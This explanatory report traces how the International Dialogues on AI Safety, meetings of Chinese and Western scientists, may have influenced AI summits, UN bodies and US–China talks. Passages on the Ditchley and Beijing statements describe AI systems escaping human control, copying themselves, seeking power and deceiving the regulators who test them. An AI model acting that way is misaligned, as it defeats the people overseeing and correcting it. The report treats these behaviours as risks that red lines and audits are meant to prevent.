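# The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their influence on government AI summits, the UN and US–China talks

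## What the International Dialogues are and how they are meant to reach governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and what governments and developers should do to prevent one. Each meeting ends with a public consensus statement that the participants sign. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

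Five meetings had taken place by the end of April 2026. IDAIS describes the first four on its page. The fifth appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

| Meeting | Venue | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley (also called Oxford) | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 (statement dated 31 October) |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace | 10–11 March 2024 |
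| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci | 5–8 September 2024 |
| Shanghai | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 |
| London | Royal Society | 17–19 April 2026 |

The sources disagree on two details. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), gives 6 September as the start of the Venice meeting, which fits IDAIS's own description of a three-day event. The more important discrepancy is the location of the first meeting. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, but Gardels's Noema magazine article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the meeting at Bletchley Park, the country house where the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1–2 November 2023. Anyone who relies on the article could easily mistake a private gathering for part of the official summit.

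Only about twenty people signed at Ditchley and about thirty in Shanghai. Most signatories are academics, but company staff have signed too, including the heads of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at Anthropic.

### Who runs the dialogues and who pays

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the Ditchley meeting and then co-founded the Forum. FAR.AI was at first the Forum's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money and carries legal responsibility for a young project. The sponsorship ended with the announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), but FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board. Partners have helped host the later meetings: the Berggruen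 Institute, a think tank that Gardels co-founded, in Venice; the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025; and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in London.

The money that funders have disclosed comes from philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, lists $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum and another $500,000 for IDAIS in its 2024 rounds, all from Tallinn. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, reports two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the Forum's work on AI policy, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page shows $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. These sums total about $2.7 million, though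 some of the money may have paid for the Forum's other work, which includes research, workshops and advising other non-profits. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs.

### Track II and the route to policy

Diplomats call talks between governments "track 1". "Track 2" talks are between people who may know ministers well but do not officially represent their governments. In "track 1.5" talks, officials take part unofficially alongside outside experts.

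IDAIS is mostly a track II dialogue, with some track 1.5 elements. The scientists first talk among themselves, and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai they then met officials or policymakers. Some signatories also hold public posts. Ong Chen Hui, who signed at Venice, is an assistant chief executive at Singapore's media and digital regulator. IDAIS also lists Wei Kai among the Shanghai signatories. He directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry.

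*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), dated 31 October 2023 like the Ditchley statement, gives a detailed account of how such meetings might influence governments. It is a guide to organising unofficial, mainly technical dialogues with Chinese and American participants and a focus on catastrophic risk. Its third author, Fynn Heide, who helped organise the International Dialogues, was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, at the time. The guide therefore gives a good idea of what at least one organiser hoped for. It is much weaker evidence that the method works, because its recommendations rest on a few historical cases, handbooks about track II talks (written mostly with violent conflicts in mind) and the authors' own judgement. The authors acknowledge that they have little experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

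The process they describe starts with building trust. Participants eat together, go on excursions and spend much of their time on technical questions, which are more likely to have a right answer than arguments about Taiwan or export controls. They follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues add that everyone should understand how little power some of the others have over their own employers. Otherwise trust suffers the first time a company or university acts against what its representative said in the room. Organisers also have to choose between inviting new people to create more relationships and inviting the same people to strengthen existing ones. IDAIS has kept a stable core. All four founders and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed each of the first four statements.

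A public statement can reassure American and Chinese developers about each other in a way that private trust cannot. Suppose each side would accept a costly safety measure if it thought the other would do the same. If each believes the other does not care, neither will act. A statement signed by people from both countries gives each side some reason to revise that belief, and because the statement is public, each also knows that the other has seen it. The statement can also recommend specific next steps. The precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research that the US National Institutes of Health later adopted. Still, a signature shows only that the signatory is worried. It does not commit any laboratory or ministry, so how much it reassures the other side depends largely on the signatory's standing at home.

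Someone then has to present the text to people in power. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai and to a group of policymakers in Venice. Its accounts of those meetings mention no serving American officials, which is a notable gap because the project depends on reassuring both sides.

Finally, some participants return to jobs inside official processes. Bengio chairs an intergovernmental scientific assessment, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on a UN advisory body. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately with the organisations they belong to, and treated the public statement as a useful extra.

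If private conversation is the main channel, most of the dialogues' influence will leave no public record. The Chatham House rule obscures it further, partly on purpose. According to the guide, one advantage of the rule is that it keeps a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who first made it. One would expect an official text not to mention IDAIS if the dialogues had no effect, but roughly the same is true if they worked as planned. The lack of a mention is therefore only weak evidence against the dialogues, though nobody can cite invisible influence as a success either.

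Supporters often point to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear weapons. Guest and colleagues note that the conferences have been credited with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Gardels adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and mentions Pugwash's 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash shows that talks between scientists can influence governments, but Chinese scientists had little part in it, and Guest and colleagues doubt how far lessons from decades ago still apply.

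### What could go wrong

Most of the warnings also come from Pugwash's history. Critics may accuse participants of helping an adversary, and officials may think that scientists are conducting foreign policy without permission. The Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash for fear of political attack. The conferences also lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. A similar backlash would leave the most safety-minded people with less influence than before. Guest and colleagues suggest neutral funding and participants from third countries as protection. But they note that most other countries with leading AI researchers are American allies, so inviting them can make the dialogue look biased against China.

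Discussions may also spread technical know-how. Safety research overlaps heavily with research into making systems more powerful, so talking frankly about safety can reveal how to build more powerful systems. That could speed up development or put advanced systems within reach of more actors, and employers who fear leaks may not let their staff attend. The authors think people should not overstate this danger, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. They seem right, at least for a meeting of professors who regularly publish their work. A related worry is that talk of very powerful AI may leave some listeners more eager to build it than to make it safe.

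Guest and colleagues also expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is funded by the central and city governments and develops advanced models itself. Its chairman, director and founding chairman all signed the Beijing statement. Such ties make it easier for ideas from the meeting to reach officials, but they may also limit what participants can say. They also make influence harder to prove, because if a later Chinese policy resembles the statement, the Chinese signatories may have been repeating a position their government already held.

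### The official processes

Four sets of official activity ran alongside the dialogues. The first, a series of international AI summits, began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, while independent experts kept full control of the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The report offers policymakers evidence but no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

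The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report in September 2024. The UN now has a permanent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

The United States and China have held their own government talks on AI, which began in Geneva in May 2024 and reached the level of Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026.

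### What would count as evidence of influence

Four kinds of evidence can connect an IDAIS statement with one of these processes:

- Contact: someone put the statement before officials. This establishes that they could have used it, and nothing about whether they did.
- Shared people: the same person signed a statement and served in an official process. This identifies a possible carrier, who may have held the same views long before the meeting.
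- Shared wording: an official text makes the same point in similar terms. How much this is worth depends on how likely officials were to write the same thing anyway.
- Attribution: an official or an official text names IDAIS as a source. This is the strongest of the four, though a polite mention in a speech is some way from proof that a policy changed.

The list leaves out timing because it proves so little. IDAIS released the Ditchley statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened and presented it as a call ahead of that event, so the summit explains the statement's timing. A text published that late could hardly have shaped a declaration that governments had been negotiating for weeks. Earlier private conversations could have, but we can't tell from the dates. Official meetings are also frequent. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) counts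 a G7 summit with AI executives at the leaders' table, the UN dialogue in Geneva and two other UN-system gatherings within about six weeks. A statement published at almost any point that spring would have come shortly before an official meeting.

A common cause behind a dialogue's statement and a government's policy is harder to rule out. For example, a scientist may believe that independent experts should test AI models before release. She says so at a dialogue in March and again in April while advising a ministry. The dialogue's statement calls for testing, and so does the ministry's policy a few months later. The statement came first, the wording may match and the same scientist was involved in both, but the policy would have been the same without the March meeting.

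Something like this is likely, because IDAIS participants have many other ways to reach governments. Singapore convened its own scientific exchange on AI safety in April 2025. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records a second in May 2026. SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a page on a Singapore government site, lists Heide as a contributor to the first. Other scientists also spoke up through Britain's four national academies, which issued *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* after Bletchley. Funding overlaps too, as Tallinn's grants have also gone to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, to the Oxford centre that co-hosted the London meeting, and to the think tanks where Guest, Aird and Heide worked when they wrote their guide.

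The ideas were in circulation before the first statement appeared. Guest and colleagues proposed that dialogues discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release and the tracking of large computing clusters, all taken from papers published earlier in 2023. They also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use powerful models and pay outsiders to attack the models in search of flaws. Any of these proposals in an official text could have come from dozens of sources. A match is stronger evidence of the dialogues' influence when it involves something unusual, such as a particular list of red lines or a specific funding target.

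That survey seems to have reached only Western experts, and Guest and colleagues wanted dialogues to find out whether Chinese experts agreed. Chinese agreement is probably the most distinctive thing IDAIS had to offer governments, though some experts in China had already signed the open letters on AI risk of early 2023. Only the officials themselves could confirm whether seeing Yao's name next to Bengio's made any of them more willing to act.

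## 2023–2024: the Ditchley and Beijing statements, the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the first US–China talks

The scientists at the first dialogue met on 18–20 October 2023 and published their statement on 31 October. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the research group that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, provides the full text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

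The signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They feared that terrorists might soon use it to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Independent auditors would check the security and safety of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. A wrong prediction would show regulators that the developer did not fully understand its own model.

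The most far-reaching demand was for red lines. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down it and every copy immediately. Before releasing a system, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that it would not cross the lines. But the scientists did not yet specify what the lines should be.

They also wanted leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. A press report quoted in *The actual statement*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, slightly understated the figure as 30 per cent.

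### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. The comparison below uses the UK Government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | Ditchley statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Existential risk to humanity | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
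| Loss of control | Systems may escape human control altogether | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Registration | Mandatory above a capability threshold | None |
| Data centres and incidents | Governments monitor both | None |
| Audit | Compulsory, by independent third parties | Safety testing and evaluations, with no outside auditor required |
| Information from developers | Risk assessments and predictions go to the authorities | Encouragement to be transparent, as the context allows |
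| Red lines and shutdown | Immediate termination of all copies | None |
| Proof of safety | Developers must satisfy regulators | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" |
| Safety spending | At least one third of AI research budgets | No figure |
| International work | A coordination process and a network of safety institutions | Further summits and a network of scientific research |

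The two texts describe mostly the same dangers, but their recommendations to governments have little in common. The declaration lets each country make policy according to its "national circumstances" and legal framework, and recommends that countries consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach. The only date it sets is for another meeting in 2024.

Some governments went a little further on testing the next day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate meeting at which the leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed cooperation with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This was the closest Bletchley came to the audits the scientists wanted, but China did not take part, so the arrangement did little for a project meant to reassure both sides.

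The scientists' and governments' wording is closest where both describe a research network. The scientists called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", and the governments promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The similarity is weak evidence of influence, since diplomats who can't agree on rules often agree to support research. The scientists also wanted the network to include governance institutions, which the governments' phrase doesn't mention.

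### Could Ditchley have shaped the declaration?

Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a draft of the Bletchley declaration dated 16 October, two days before the scientists met. The draft already warned of catastrophic harm and included a passage on AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October.

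The published statement therefore came too late. Participants could still have approached the negotiators privately in the few days after the meeting, but if any of them sought stronger wording, they didn't get it. Where the draft and final text can be compared, the language moved away from the scientists' position. The final declaration replaces the passage about systems seeking influence with a reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and it describes some capabilities as "potentially harmful" where the draft had "potentially dangerous".

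The dialogue is also not needed to explain why China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the initiative called on developers to keep AI under human control, backed risk-based testing and warned of misuse by terrorists. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who represented China at Bletchley, drew on the initiative in his speech there.

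The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises the consultations held before the summit. It lists partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute and mentions 24 events, but not Ditchley. Some people at those events had asked for clarity about government "red lines for deployment", so even the scientists' most distinctive phrase had reached officials through these consultations.

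According to Concordia AI, the demand for one third of research spending also appeared in a separate article from the same month, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called for registration too. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among its 24 authors. Even if a government had adopted the figure, nobody could have told which of the two texts it came from.

### Which signatories went to Bletchley

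The press report quoted on LessWrong described several Chinese academics who had signed the statement as attending the summit, but public documents confirm only one, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He chaired a discussion of unpredictable advances in AI, according to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the roundtable chairs' summaries. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Zeng's academy among the organisations attending, but not Tsinghua, where Yao and Zhang work, or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose chairman had also signed. Yao, Zhang and the chairman may have attended under other affiliations.

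Russell, one of the Western signatories, was due to attend, according to CHAI's *AI Safety Summit by UK Government* (2023). The list of organisations also includes Bengio's institute Mila, the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, and the OECD, where the signatory Karine Perset works. It does not name the people they sent.

Some of the scientists' ideas did come up in the discussions. Participants in a roundtable on the role of scientists wanted "non-removable off switches" and thought that companies should have to prove their products safe. Zeng's group pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model once its developer has released it, a serious problem for a plan to shut down all copies. The chairs' notes do not identify who made each remark, and the British government published them with a warning that they were not its policy.

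Russell also spoke publicly outside the Dialogues. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes his speeches and media appearances before the Bletchley summit as a powerful case for taking existential risk seriously. Summit participants who found him persuasive may never have heard of the Ditchley meeting.

The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that Britain had commissioned Bengio to lead the assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. He was clearly a link between the dialogues and the assessment, but Britain had already proposed such a report in documents that accompanied the draft of 16 October.

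### Beijing's five red lines

The second dialogue, on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the list that Ditchley had lacked. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, which the signatories expected to extend at later meetings:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must be unable to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system that is about as capable, or more so, also counts.
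- **Power seeking.** AI systems must not act in ways that unduly expand their own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development.** AI must not make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, and must not breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** AI must not be capable of launching, on its own, a cyberattack that does serious financial damage or harm on a similar scale.
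- **Deception.** AI must not be capable of regularly misleading the people who design or regulate it about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the ban on deception, because tests are of little use if a system can fool the people running them. Some of the other wording would be hard to enforce. A regulator can test before release whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but the line on power seeking prohibits an action rather than an ability, and that action may happen only after release. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also don't specify where a line lies. The signatories recognised this problem and called for ways to turn the lines into tests before any system came close to crossing them.

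Under the Beijing signatories' enforcement plan, countries would first require registration of models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. National regulators would then adopt globally aligned requirements. An international audit would check whether a country's rules met the standard, and the country's access to global markets would depend on the result. The Ditchley statement had no comparable plan, because its obligations fell mainly on developers and each government was to enforce them at home. The Beijing signatories also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), and they wanted its benefits shared broadly.

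As at Ditchley, developers would have to demonstrate safety, which they could do with rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. The statement also repeated the demand that one third of research budgets go to safety. Later that month, however, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reported that Zhang Hongjiang, a signatory and the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had publicly supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent.

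According to the same newsletter, the statement had 24 signatories, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Concordia AI found Zhang's and Li's signatures notable because neither man had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, though it added that the statement did not bind their companies. It also said that British government officials had signed, which would have directly linked the statement to one of the next summit's hosts. However, IDAIS's own list of signatories includes no British officials.

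### The meeting with Chinese officials

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI developer 01.AI. A press release from FAR.AI, one of the organisers, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The organisers do not name the officials or their ministries, and a polite reception would be normal at an event co-hosted by a state-funded Chinese institute.

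A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* went further and interpreted the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". This is partly plausible, since senior officials would probably have stayed away from a meeting their government disliked. But their attendance does not show that the government had adopted the scientists' proposals. It also does not show that the officials helped write the text, which the organisers say the scientists had finished on the first day.

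Two weeks later, on 24 March, Wu Zhaohui spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, a high-level venue for foreign experts and business leaders. Concordia AI found no new official position in his speech.

Chinese leaders later became more explicit. By October 2024, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank. These calls are consistent with the Beijing statement, but also with the initiative that Xi had announced before the Ditchley statement was published. The Carnegie analysis discusses Bletchley at length, which Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised.

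### Thresholds at Seoul

Ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue, governments and companies met in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company could reduce them, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

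Like a red line, a threshold of this kind specifies in advance when a developer must stop. The main difference is that the Beijing signatories wanted the same limits for everyone, with regulators to enforce them, while the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary and name no forbidden capability. They also let a company continue with a dangerous model if it judges its safeguards good enough, an exception the Beijing red lines don't include.

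The governments' own text is closer to the Beijing list. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that ministers from 27 nations had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Their Ministerial Statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), cites help with chemical or biological weapons as one example. It also refers to systems that evade human oversight through deception or by replicating themselves without explicit human approval. The statement covers three of the five Beijing concerns, one in very similar words.

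This is the best example of shared wording from the period, though officials could have found the same ideas elsewhere. In March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, OpenAI published results from an outside test of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 covered the same danger. British officials were building their own testing institute and would have known this work well.

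The ministers' statement is the text that most resembles the red lines the scientists wrote in Beijing. China did not join it, although the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant.

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing statement in March, and by May his company had accepted a public commitment. The dialogue may have influenced him, since he had shown no major concern about such risks before. But ByteDance was not on the list, and its head of research had also signed in Beijing. Zhipu may have had other reasons to join, such as wanting recognition abroad beside Google and OpenAI. Without an account from the company, it is hard to tell how much the dialogue mattered.

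### The first government talks between the United States and China

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that works on catastrophic AI risk, lists this agreement among the signs that China takes the dangers seriously.

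IDAIS may have helped the US–China talks in Geneva, though the evidence is limited. Its participants had spoken to senior Chinese officials two months earlier, and the Beijing statement called for cooperation between governments. But the organisers did not name the officials, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had a part in the talks.

The nuclear agreement has little in common with the dialogues' statements. Neither the Ditchley nor the Beijing statement addresses who or what may order a nuclear strike, and the Beijing statement's line on weapons concerns AI that helps people design them. The agreement came from an older arms control debate, in which the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in charge of such decisions. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, published before the Geneva talks, two analysts of Chinese politics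 judged that Beijing already shared this view. One of them pointed to a March 2024 UN speech in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for human control of relevant weapon systems at all times. The same analyst thought Beijing might hesitate to promise this explicitly because of its other disputes with Washington. If the analyst was right, more scientific agreement would not have removed this political obstacle.

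Other unofficial channels have a better claim than the Ditchley statement to have influenced the US–China talks. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. On 13 October he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs, urging Biden and Xi to discuss the subject when both came to San Francisco in November. They did so a month later. The article had named the leaders, the topic and the occasion, while the Ditchley signatories had asked in general terms for an "international coordination process". Kissinger also had personal access to Xi that few scientists could equal. But officials were already preparing the summit, so he and Allison may partly have been recommending something they knew was likely.

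The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, four years before IDAIS began. Its participants include former officials who know how defence ministries work. It focuses on military uses of AI, so it was far better placed than IDAIS to help prepare an agreement on nuclear weapons. The evidence that it did so is also circumstantial, because neither government credited any of these channels when announcing the presidents' agreement.

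The channels also overlap. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing statement, has also been a leading figure on the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes her as one of the "key policy entrepreneurs" in Chinese AI governance, with strong connections to the government and abroad. If she relayed the case for talks with Washington, she could have drawn on five years of Brookings discussions as easily as on two days with the scientists.

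## 2024–2025: the Venice and Shanghai statements, the UN advisory body, the International AI Safety Report and the Paris summit

The Beijing signatories had listed five red lines, but regulators still could not tell how close a system was to crossing one. Participants in the third dialogue took up this problem in Venice in September 2024. They discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and ways to verify developers' claims, then signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. The signatories used the term because an AI catastrophe that began in one country could harm people in every country. They asked states to cooperate on safety even while competing to build more capable AI.

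Their most immediate proposal was emergency preparedness agreements, under which each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would agree, through a new international body, on minimum measures such as registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). The body could later help enforce safety standards, for example by making market access depend on compliance, as the Beijing signatories had also suggested.

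A "safety assurance framework" would determine how much each developer had to prove. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model might be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Developers would also monitor their models after release and shut one down if somebody used it under conditions the safety case did not cover. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write safety cases, but the signatories admitted that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not exist yet.

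The third proposal was for research on verification. Rival states have little reason to accept limits on AI if they cannot check each other's compliance. The scientists wanted new international funds to pay for methods of checking a developer's test results without exposing its secrets. States might later use similar methods on each other, through outside audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories asked only that the new funds grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, and did not repeat the earlier demand for one third of research budgets.

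Some of these ideas came from governments and companies. The signatories credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with leading states to create AI safety institutes, and they described their framework as a way to harmonise voluntary commitments that companies had already made. When an IDAIS statement resembles an official text, the scientists may therefore have borrowed from official work.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights commissioner, joined the scientists' meeting with policymakers on the second day and signed the statement. So did two people who could use the proposals in their work: Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee that writes technical standards for AI.

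### The UN advisory body's report

The UN advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024, eleven days after the Venice meeting ended.

| Subject | Venice statement | UN advisory body |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophe through misuse or loss of control | Gaps in governance and unequal access to AI, as well as risks |
| New institutions | A body to make sure states adopt minimum safety measures | A scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue and a small UN office for AI |
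| Incidents | Authorities commit to reporting | Governments share serious incidents voluntarily |
| Standards | Safety cases and independent audits for the most capable models | An exchange where standards organisations and others compare their work |
| Money | Funds for research on safety and verification | A fund to help poorer countries use and develop AI |
| Enforcement | Possible loss of market access | None for now |

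The two groups came closest to agreeing on enforcement. The UN advisers thought that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious, but they did not recommend creating one yet.

Zeng Yi belonged to both the dialogues and the UN advisory body, but the Venice statement came too late to have much effect on the body's final report, which was due within days. Zeng had signed the Ditchley and Beijing statements and could have raised ideas from them earlier. But he was one of nearly forty members, and the body's interim report had already discussed monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses in December 2023, three months before the Beijing dialogue.

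### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio has led since the Bletchley summit, shares many more people with IDAIS. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings from 75 experts in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributors and came out shortly before the Paris summit. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out before the New Delhi summit. At least ten people who signed an IDAIS statement have worked on these editions.

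| Signatory | First IDAIS statement signed | Role in the report | Editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Ditchley, October 2023 | Chair | Interim, 2025, 2026 |
| Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Ditchley, October 2023 | Senior advisers | Interim, 2025, 2026 |
| Ed Felten, Dawn Song | Ditchley, October 2023 | Senior advisers | Interim, 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | Ditchley, October 2023 | China's nominee on the advisory panel | Interim, 2025 |
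| Elizabeth Seger | Ditchley, October 2023 | Writer | 2025, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Beijing, March 2024 | Senior adviser | 2025, 2026 |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Venice, September 2024 | Secretariat | Interim, 2025, 2026 |

IDAIS shows later job titles beside earlier signatures, which can make these links look older than they are. Its list for Ditchley describes Bengio as chair of the scientific report, although Britain announced his appointment two days after the Ditchley statement came out. IDAIS also calls Hinton a Nobel laureate beside his Beijing signature of March 2024, although he won the prize seven months later. Prud'homme, by contrast, was already working on the report months before he signed at Venice.

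The dialogues may have helped these people work together. All four founders of IDAIS contributed to every edition of the report, and they had met at Ditchley and in Beijing before the interim report appeared. But their eminence alone could explain why the report's organisers wanted them. Any government looking for a chair or senior advisers in 2023 would have considered Turing Award winners.

The report's rule against specific policy recommendations also limited how signatories could use their roles in it. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published that October, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) repeated that neither the report nor its government-nominated panel endorses any particular policy. Bengio therefore could not use it to call for red lines or registration, whatever he had signed elsewhere. If the report cited an IDAIS statement, that would prove little about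 the dialogues' influence, since several of the writers' advisers had signed one.

Signatories could more easily have affected which dangers the report covers. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities" and dropped earlier topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and harm to the environment. That brought it closer to the subjects of the dialogues. In his foreword, Bengio instead attributes the change to wide consultation and a wish to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel rather than duplicate it.

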